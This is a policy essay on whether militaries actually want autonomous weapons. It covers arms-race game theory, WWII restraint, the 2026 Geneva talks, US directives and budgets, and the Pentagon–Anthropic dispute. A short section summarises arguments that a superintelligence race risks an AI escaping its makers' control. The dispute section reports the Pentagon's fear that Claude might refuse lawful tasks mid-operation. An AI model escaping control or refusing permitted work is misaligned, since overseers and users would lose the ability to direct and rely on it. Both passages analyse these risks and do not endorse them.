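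Britain was also the first to use tanks. It sent 49 to the Somme for an attack on 15 September 1916, but only about two-thirds reached their starting positions. Critics have argued ever since that General Haig gave away the secret for a small local gain. France first used its own tanks the following April, and Germany did so in March 1918, eighteen months after the British attack.

A rival can reduce the advantage of a new weapon without matching it. Germany built only about twenty tanks of its own design during the war and relied more on captured British ones, so Britain and France kept their lead in numbers until the armistice. But by then German troops had learned to stop tanks with field guns, wide trenches and armour-piercing bullets.

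The German army adopted the tank late but gained the most from it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, while Britain experimented with a mechanised force in 1927 and soon disbanded it. German officers studied foreign ideas, trained secretly in the Soviet Union and formed their first three armoured divisions in 1935. Germany defeated France in 1940, although France and its allies had at least as many tanks. German crews had better radio communication, and their commanders concentrated the tanks and coordinated them with aircraft and infantry. French mistakes contributed to the defeat, but organisation mattered more than having the idea first.

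### When it pays to be first

A lead is worth most if war comes while it lasts. If the chance of a major war beginning is 2 percent a year, the chance that one begins during an eight-month lead is about 1.3 percent, and during a ten-year lead about 18 percent. A country already at war doesn't face this uncertainty, which helps explain why Ukraine and Russia compete over improvements that may last only weeks. Even in wartime, the leader needs enough of the new weapon to exploit the surprise, and Britain had too few tanks to do so on the Somme.

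Being first also helps if the leader can keep improving faster than others copy. Britain's shipyards let it do this, and supporters of the data loop expect footage to let the leader in military AI do the same. The benefits of an early success can also outlast the technical lead if the success brings a gain that rivals cannot easily reverse, such as captured territory.

Coming second is better when the leader's failures are damaging and visible. The US Army learned the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode by shooting down friendly aircraft, while other forces could learn of them by reading the inquiries. A follower also knows that the weapon works, and perhaps how to defeat it. Waiting is particularly attractive when equipment becomes outdated quickly, since a force that buys thousands of drones in peacetime may find them obsolete when it needs them.

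Under these conditions, a peacetime force has little reason to rush to field a drone that searches for any vehicle. The parts are on sale, much of the software is easy to copy, and a rival's lead in the technology would probably be short. The case for starting early is stronger for uncrewed fighters, because a follower might need a decade to catch up. That is a reason to begin development, but not necessarily to let the aircraft choose their targets.

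A force can wait safely only if it prepares. It needs engineers who understand the technology, factories that can switch production, and troops who have practised with something similar. It could do most of this with drones that need a person's approval before they attack. It is much less certain that exercises can replace what Ukrainian and Russian units learn in combat, and no force that has waited has yet had to test this in war.

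## Whether rivalry overrides reluctance

A force that could otherwise wait may still build a weapon it dislikes, because it fears that a rival will field the weapon first. If the rival reasons the same way, both may end up with weapons that neither wanted. A simple game shows when this should happen.

### Two countries and one choice

Suppose two rival countries each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to field a drone that searches for its own targets or to hold back. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

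The first case is a country that wants an edge over its rival. It ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst): fielding autonomous weapons alone 4, both holding back 3, both fielding them 2, and holding back alone 1. Fielding them gets the country 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. It therefore fields them no matter what it expects the rival to do. A rival with the same ranking does the same, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

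The unwillingness claim implies a different ranking. If both countries dislike the weapon, both holding back is worth 4 and fielding alone only 3. Each country's best choice now depends on what it expects of the other. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back, and treat the ranks as amounts, so that moving from 1 to 2 is worth as much as moving from 3 to 4. Then

value of holding back = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

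value of fielding = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p exceeds 50 percent. Two reluctant countries can therefore both hold back indefinitely if they trust each other, but they will both field the drone if they don't. This second game is called a trust dilemma.

A training advantage can change the numbers in two ways. If a country that holds back alone falls far behind, that outcome might be worth −3 instead of 1. The value of holding back is then 7p − 3, where p is the chance that the rival also holds back, and holding back is the better choice only if p exceeds five-sixths, or about 83 percent. Or fielding the weapon alone might bring such a large advantage that it is worth 5 even to a country that dislikes the weapon. Fielding is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to hold back no longer gives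 the country a reason to do the same.

| Outcome for one country | It wants an edge | It dislikes the weapon | It dislikes the weapon, but falls far behind if it holds back alone | It dislikes the weapon, but gains a great deal by fielding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It fields alone | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both field | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
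| Best choice | Field | Hold back if p > 50% | Hold back if p > 83% | Field |

Let L be what a country loses by holding back when its rival fields autonomous weapons, and G what it gains by holding back when its rival does too. Holding back is the better choice if the country's confidence that its rival will also hold back exceeds L/(L + G). In the two middle cases, this threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6. L should be small for cheap drones, where a rival's lead is probably short, and larger for uncrewed fighters.

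Strong enough reluctance can also outweigh rivalry. If a country would rather hold back alone than have both sides field the weapon, it should hold back even if it is certain that its rival won't. Commanders might feel this way about a drone that often attacks its own side, since a rival's decision to buy such a drone gives them no reason to buy one too. An officer with Selva's moral objection might feel the same about a reliable drone. Where trust between rivals is low, the unwillingness claim holds only if reluctance is this strong. The officers in Lushenko's survey who supported AI systems they did not trust seem not to have been this reluctant.

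### What the game leaves out

Real governments have more than two options. A country can develop and test a searching drone, store the software without fielding the drone, and respond within weeks if a rival fields one first. This reduces the disadvantage of holding back alone. But the rival sees the preparations and may conclude that the country is about to field the drone.

The game also assumes that both countries have the same preferences. If one wants an advantage, it will field the drone, and the other will follow once it realises this, however much its officers dislike the idea. American reluctance therefore protects against autonomous weapons only if Russian and Chinese leaders share it or if it is very strong. More rivals make restraint harder. If three rivals decide independently, a country that needs to be 83 percent sure that none will field the drone must be about 94 percent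 sure of each.

People within a country may also rank the outcomes differently. A general who would answer for the drone's mistakes may most prefer that both sides hold back, while a minister who fears losing a war may most prefer that their side alone fields the drone. A supplier profits from either side's purchases. The numbers in the table represent the preferences of whoever makes the decision. In the United States that person is often a civilian, so rivalry can override commanders' reluctance without changing their minds.

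### Gas, submarines and bombing

The Second World War offers a test, because Britain and Germany had each promised not to use some of their weapons in certain ways. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro compared poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, and the bombing of cities. Many people considered all three abhorrent before the war. Restraint soon broke down at sea and in the air, but neither country used gas against the other's forces.

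Legro attributes the difference mainly to organisational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how it should fight. Services pushed for the use of weapons that suited their preferred way of fighting and neglected those that did not, even when the enemy gave them good reason to change.

Britain and Germany had both accepted rules that required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. German submarine officers had prepared for a campaign against trade and remembered how close the last one had come to success. Germany dropped the restrictions step by step within months. British admirals thought mostly about battleships, and Britain kept its own submarines under restrictions until the Norwegian campaign of April 1940, well after Germany had broken the rules.

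Leaders of the Royal Air Force had built their service's identity on bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force gave more attention to supporting the army. In May 1940, a day after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, Britain began bombing industry in Germany. Germany had the larger bomber force but began its sustained attack on London only in September, after British raids on Berlin.

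Neither the British nor the German army had made gas part of its doctrine. The German army relied on moving fast, and contaminated ground would have slowed it. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of the British Army proposed using gas on the beaches, and officers on his staff objected. Churchill liked the idea and Britain prepared to use gas, but the invasion never came.

The main rival explanation is that each side did what it expected to benefit from and held back where it feared retaliation. Britain depended on imports by sea and Germany did not, so Germany gained more from unrestricted submarine warfare. Both sides could answer a gas attack with gas. Germany had nerve agents that Britain lacked, but an adviser told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not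 retaliate with gas.

Fear of retaliation explains the restraint over gas at least as well as culture does, and Germany's interests are enough to explain its submarine campaign. Legro's cultural theory explains bombing better than it explains those cases, because Britain escalated even though Germany had more bombers. Critics can reply that Britain was losing the battle of France and had little else to strike with. British restraint at sea is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that rivalry always overrides reluctance, because the Royal Navy took months to break the rules after Germany had done so.

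All three cases concern the use of weapons that both sides already had. Germany made roughly 12,000 tons of the nerve agent tabun, and Britain built up large stocks of mustard gas. Rivalry led both countries to build these stockpiles, though reluctance and fear kept gas off the battlefield. A force could likewise buy drones with a target-search function and order its units to leave it off. This restraint would be weaker than the restraint on gas, because on any mission a unit that loses its radio link has a reason to switch the function on, and the enemy might not be able to tell that it had.

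Culture can also work against restraint. The Royal Air Force wanted to bomb Germany because it saw bombing as its purpose. Officers in the planned Autonomous Warfare Command could come to want autonomous weapons for the same reason, whether or not a rival has them.

### Why a race can defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma, because winning it would be so dangerous. They describe three ways in which the attempt could ruin the country that made it:

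- *War.* Rivals who expect to lose their nuclear deterrent have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If they can steal the work instead, they keep pace, and the race has gained its leader nothing.
- *Loss of control.* An AI system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also threaten its maker if the maker could not control it. A race leaves less time to work on control.
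- *Concentrated power.* The few people in charge of such a system could overturn their own government, including the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

They concede that a government might still race. In their example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. The leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, so they build it. They would decide differently if they were confident that China would hold back.

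Katzke and Futerman think that this confidence need not be high. In their version of the game, each country gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. (Their table matches their text only if the second player's payoff is read first.) The rule above gives a required confidence of about 11 percent, so even poor inspections might be enough. But the 0 looks much too mild for an outcome they describe elsewhere as the worst a state can suffer. If restraint alone is worth −100, the required confidence rises to about 93 percent. They are right that a trust dilemma leaves room for cooperation, but how good the inspections must be depends almost entirely on how badly a country would fare if its rival cheated.

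The three dangers hardly apply to a drone that hunts vehicles. No nuclear power would start a war with another to stop it from buying such drones, and a few faulty ones cannot overthrow their owner. A milder version of the second danger applies, because a force that skips testing to keep up with a rival may field weapons that hit its own troops. It would be worse off for having hurried, even if the rival had hurried too.

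Inspection is also much harder for drones. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal how to defeat the country being inspected. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that agreements succeed most easily when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces. A project to build superintelligence might meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. AI in general meets neither, and Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all of it to fail. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones.

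An agreement to give up drones that search for their own targets would be hard to verify, because such a drone and a piloted one can be the same aircraft with different software. An inspector would have to read the code, which would reveal how to fool the drone, and the owner could load another version the next day. Countries that would gladly give up these drones together may therefore never be confident enough in each other's compliance to do it.

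### Is there an AI arms race?

How governments describe the competition partly determines whether they expect their rivals to hold back. Hegseth's AI strategy calls it a race. An Associated Press report published by Business Standard, *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, similarly describes a "high-tech arms race" in which the United States and Russia want few limits on what they can build.

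Several researchers reject the description of AI competition as an arms race. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that scholars use "arms race" for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast in response to each other, and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. Heather Roff objected in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that AI is a set of techniques with many uses, unlike warheads or battleships, which rivals can count and try to outnumber. In *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018), Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding noted that American and Chinese researchers build on each other's work, so one country's progress is not simply the other's loss.

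Other critics worry about the effects of the phrase itself. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage countries to neglect safety and could bring about the race it describes. The trust dilemma explains how such talk could start a race. If leaders in both countries hear every day that the other side is racing, each will think the other unlikely to hold back, and both will field the weapon even though they would have preferred mutual restraint.

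Scharre's argument about spending is his most dated. If Congress approved the nearly $55 billion that the Pentagon planned in 2026 for its autonomous warfare group, the increase would be hard to call ordinary growth. Russia and Ukraine also fit his definition closely, since each changes its drones and jammers in response to the other, sometimes within weeks. The definition fits the United States and China less well, because much of their heavy spending on AI is commercial and it is difficult to show that a particular Chinese weapon led to a particular American one.

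The absence of an arms race would give little support to the claim that armed forces are unwilling to build autonomous weapons. Scharre himself thought that, even without abnormal growth in spending, competition could push armed forces to cut back on testing or to speed up combat until people could no longer control it.

### The Geneva talks of 2026

A treaty could let reluctant countries hold back together. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had two chances in 2026 to move towards one.

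In the first week of September the convention's expert group met to finish its draft elements of an agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries to win support.

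The group adopted its text by consensus that evening, but the following week Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama's delegate regretted that the text lacked ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgment.

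At the same meeting, the military powers were far from agreeing with the countries that wanted a treaty. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages, which could make their use less harmful under the laws of war. He wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The American delegate praised the text and asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, without explicitly rejecting a treaty. India's delegate warned against stigmatising the technology and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". China's asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Turkey had already told the expert group at its last session that the work should not become a step towards binding rules, according to the United Nations transcript.

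The decision fell to a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference's chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding text, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving its legal status open. The week before the conference, Russia's foreign ministry had called it "premature" to develop restrictions or prohibitions, Business Standard reported.

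Russia then held up the work on procedural grounds. It blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that the final session ran past four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November.

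The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. "Elaborate" was a compromise. Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, says Russia refused to accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president said only that some delegations had objected to the word. The experts may recommend a binding protocol at the end of the two years, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this path was "still open", A News reported. But the governments did not commit to binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) pointed out. The United States got neither its five years nor a guarantee that the result would be non-binding.

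Support for a treaty had grown in the meantime. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft. By August 2026 there were more than 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), including 66 parties to the convention, just over half its members. In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations. However, the convention works by consensus, so a single country could still block an agreement in Geneva. The outcome therefore reflects what the least willing governments would accept.

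The result does not prove that rivalry overrides reluctance, because the positions of the United States and Russia have other possible explanations. If both countries disliked autonomous weapons and trusted inspections, they should have welcomed a treaty. They resisted one, so either they do not prefer mutual restraint or they doubt that a treaty would secure it. Their public arguments support the first explanation, since both say that existing law is enough and Russia also sees benefits in the weapons. But governments seldom admit to fearing a rival, so these may not be their only reasons. Diplomats also speak for their governments, whose views may differ from those of the officers who would have to use the weapons.

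Supporters of a treaty point to blinding lasers, which the convention's members banned in 1995, before any army depended on them. But AI-guided drones are already in daily use in Ukraine. The November mandate includes no moratorium, so countries can keep developing and fielding autonomous weapons while the experts write.

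## What governments and armed forces have decided and bought since 2012

A government's approvals and purchases are better evidence of its preferences than speeches or survey answers, because money spent on one weapon can't be spent on another. But a purchase is evidence of a preference only if it is clear who made the decision. In the United States, civilians have made most of the important decisions on autonomous weapons since 2012, so American policy is weak evidence of what the armed services want.

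### The rules of 2012 and 2023

On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, the civilian Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09, which set conditions for autonomous weapons but did not ban them. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, whether they came from human error, faulty code or enemy hacking.

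The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 because the original's ten-year term had run out, according to Lawfare. Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible, called the result "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The revised directive still did not prohibit any particular weapon, and Human Rights Watch thought it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

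A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot count the weapons that the services have put forward for the Directive's special review. That count would show a lot about what the services want. As Breaking Defense explained, a programme needs its first approval only when it leaves the research stage. A service can therefore experiment with target-selecting software for years without applying, which makes an application a serious sign of intent. Dozens of applications for searching drones would more or less refute the unwillingness claim for the United States, and none in a decade would support it.

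### A doctrine from the Joint Staff

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 is better evidence of military opinion, because it came from the uniformed side of the Pentagon. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV carried, that the changes followed a multi-year process and drew on exercises and wargames. If so, the work probably began before Hegseth took office in January 2025, and he cannot be the only source of the idea that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

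The same officers told commanders to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". In an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting, they wrote that automation does not replace human thinking. They also kept commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas, whatever tools they use.

The passage about complete autonomy is a conditional forecast that an officer could have written whether they welcomed or dreaded the prospect. The reasons it gives, speed and adversaries' progress, concern what war may force the United States to do. The passage therefore supports the argument from rivalry better than it supports the view that officers want autonomy for its own sake.

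A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true even though Patriot and the ship's gun select targets in automatic mode, since both follow fixed rules and many people would not call them AI.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that.

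The deadline fell on 3 September. By early December there seems to have been no public report that the Pentagon had issued a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force and outsiders can't say what will change. The Pentagon may have finished the work quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so part of the policy may never become public.

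The memorandum gives some hints about the new text. Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and he wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers". But he also requires all the AI they adopt to be "controllable", which he defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. On a strict reading, a drone that searches for targets without a radio link fails this test, because nobody can monitor it in flight. On a looser reading, correcting the software after the mission would be enough. The 2023 Directive would allow such a drone if the right officials approved it, so the memorandum could justify a stricter rule than the existing one, depending on who drafts it.

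The rewrite drew attention to a policy document that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls relatively obscure. Tan argued in July that the document's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether adversaries might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allied countries against hosting American forces, and how the Pentagon would guard against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. If an accident could lead an ally to close an American air base, competition with a rival is a reason to be cautious as well as to move quickly.

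### Replicator and the $54.6 billion request

Civilians also set the goal for Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in August 2023. Steckler found that the services delivered hundreds of systems instead of the promised several thousand. Most were Switchblades, whose targets are chosen by an operator watching a video feed. Replicator could therefore have met its goal without adding many autonomous weapons as the Directive defines them.

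Hegseth told an Army conference in October 2026 that the department had no programme for one-way attack drones when he arrived, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Switchblade, which flies one way and explodes.

His own request is much larger. For the 2027 budget year the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $226 million the group had in 2026, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). But MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that Hegseth said roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. By early December Congress had not approved that request,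 and the rival proposals were much smaller.

| Proposal | Who backed it | Amount for defence | What had become of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconciliation request | Trump and Hegseth | $350 billion | The chair of the House Armed Services Committee said it was "not going to happen" |
| House budget resolution | The House majority | $60 billion | Passed the House, then stalled in the Senate |
| Smaller reconciliation bill | The same committee chair, Mike Rogers | About $100 billion | Rogers thought it had better prospects |
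| Transfer to the regular defence bill | Republican appropriators in the Senate | Nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request | Appropriators had released their bill |

Defense Daily reported Rogers's remarks in *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* and the Senate figure in *Rogers Won’t Seek Waiver To Retain Top GOP Spot On HASC*. The House intended its $60 billion mainly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, which would leave little for drones.

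Legislators were arguing over the size of the defence budget and the procedure for passing it, and nothing in these disagreements suggests that they were rejecting autonomy. The Pentagon put almost all the money for drones in reconciliation, the least certain part of its request, and kept most of the services' established programmes in the regular budget. This may reflect how much each mattered to the people who drew up the budget. It may also have been convenient, since reconciliation suits a sudden large increase. Hegseth said he would "love" to use the regular process. Officials including his comptroller, Jay Hurst, acknowledged that some priorities might have to wait until 2028 if Congress refused the full sum.

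### Autonomous Warfare Command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a command for robotic warfare, led by a four-star general, in its draft of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). That month Hegseth ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to him (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He announced the new robotic warfare command on 30 September.

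Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run Project Agincourt, issued a timetable on 30 November. West is a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. Vincent, who obtained their memo, lists these dates:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and on its other "service-like authorities".
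- 7 January 2027: send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin work.

Congress could still disrupt this schedule, because a new combatant command needs authority in law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had doubts about the command. West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the defense secretary could delegate his existing authorities. That might produce a headquarters with a budget and staff, but without the independence of a service.

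The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones. West and Strasiser did not say in that statement who should choose the targets, and the command could fulfil most of the mission by buying remotely piloted drones in large numbers.

The command also may not control the most advanced aircraft. According to *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, an article on the Russian news site Newsinfo.ru, the services kept the largest programmes when Hegseth created the single manager, including the Navy's uncrewed tanker and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters. The Air Force plans to have at least 500 of them by 2032. Mark Cancian, an analyst at CSIS, expects friction, partly because the word "drone" covers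 both a $500 quadcopter and a $150 million surveillance aircraft.

Suppliers also have a say in these decisions. On the day he announced the command, Hegseth named Elon Musk of SpaceX, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the drone maker Anduril, to lead Project Meridian, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project will study future warfare to find gaps in American capabilities, and its report is due on 28 January 2027. Anduril builds one of the Air Force's new uncrewed jets, so Luckey will help define needs that his company could be paid to meet.

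### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office published its survey of ten military AI projects on 14 October 2026, two weeks after Hegseth's announcement. KJZZ reports that officials admitted risks and gaps in requirements, and that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are non-binding guidance.

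The office that helps teams apply the principles was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) adds that nearly half of the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished and that its main coordinating council went months without meeting. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the oversight body's duties and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

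Neglect of this kind is poor evidence that anyone wants weapons they cannot control. Project teams told the auditors that they would do more if they had more expert help, which suggests they were willing but lacked the means. But the survey does weaken the claim that armed forces don't want such weapons, because if commanders' dislike of unpredictable weapons had shaped what the Pentagon did, the office that exists to catch unpredictable behaviour should have been easy to staff. A force can want control and still fail to fund it, as the Army did with training for its Patriot crews.

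### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic wanted tighter limits on autonomous weapons than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and the company signed a $200 million contract that July. In September 2025 the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon refused to accept those two. Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that every vendor accept "any lawful use" of its models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

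Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better software could resolve the first objection but not the second, and American officers have raised both. The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out, and it feared that Claude might refuse a task during an operation.

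On 4 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The label stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results so far conflict:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the department had violated the company's freedom of speech. She wrote that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, in a passage quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News story.
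- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The company's good intentions did not matter, because the law turned on what it did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

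Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

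In the dispute, the Pentagon was willing to lose a supplier whose model it was using on classified networks, including for operations against Iran, rather than accept a written limit. Somebody there therefore values keeping the option of autonomous weapons open. That does not prove the Pentagon meant to put Claude in one. Models of that size do not fit on a small drone, and a customer may object to a supplier's veto over missions it never intends to carry out. Trump, Hegseth and the Pentagon's civilian spokesman argued the department's case in public, so the dispute is again better evidence of what civilian leaders want than of what the services want.

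In June, Trump made the principle general policy with NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. A supplier can still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but if it does sell, it will find it hard to keep a say over how its model is used. If a competitor's model is only a few months behind, refusing may not delay a weapon for long.

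### Britain and Israel

Britain's policy since 2022 has been to oppose AI weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". There is little evidence about who wants to relax the requirement that a human choose every target. Semafor quoted only one official, taking the quote from the *Financial Times*. The official was anonymous and may have been a civilian or an officer, so the report does not show that British commanders want the change. Britain had made no decision by early December.

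The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile, in service since 2005, can search an area for armoured vehicles with its own radar. For Afghanistan, where civilians and friendly troops were often close to the target, the air force introduced a version that could also follow a laser, so that a person could mark exactly what to hit. Britain thus paid to add human control to a weapon that could already find its own targets. It also kept the radar, which fits the view that commanders want autonomy in some settings and human control in others.

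Israel's arms industry followed a similar course. The state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries first built the Harpy, which attacks enemy radars without an operator's approval. It then developed the Harop, which has a camera and a radio link that let an operator choose a target and call off the attack. The company has sold both weapons.

These sales show what an exporter's customers will buy, but we can learn less from them about Israel's own forces. The use of Lavender suggests that Israeli officers will accept very light human review when they are under pressure to strike many targets. But Lavender recommended targets for people to approve and did not launch weapons, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous officers.

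### Russia and China

Russia's statements in Geneva and its use of AI drones in Ukraine both suggest that it wants to keep every option open. Its civilian leaders have also reorganised the armed forces around drones. In December 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, an economist by training, announced a plan for a separate branch of uncrewed systems forces. As in the United States, the plan covered drones in general. Russian commanders' own views on machines that choose targets are almost unknown, because an officer who publicly disagreed with the government would risk his career or worse.

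American leaders worry about China more than any other rival, but less is known about its preferences than about Russia's. In October, according to TRT Haber, Hegseth described an unnamed rival's military build-up as possibly the largest in history, but he was talking about the number of weapons, not who controls them. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They defined these as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, a definition so narrow that hardly any real weapon would meet it. China may have taken this position to look restrained while giving up nothing, or because it sincerely feared uncontrollable weapons and saw no harm in other autonomous ones.

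The Chinese armed forces serve the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with commanders in most units. This could make the party keener on autonomous weapons, because software does not plot, defect or refuse to fire. Xi Jinping has removed so many senior officers for corruption or disloyalty that he evidently doubts the people he has. Hill and Gerras attributed this motive, the wish for forces that will stay loyal, to authoritarian rulers.

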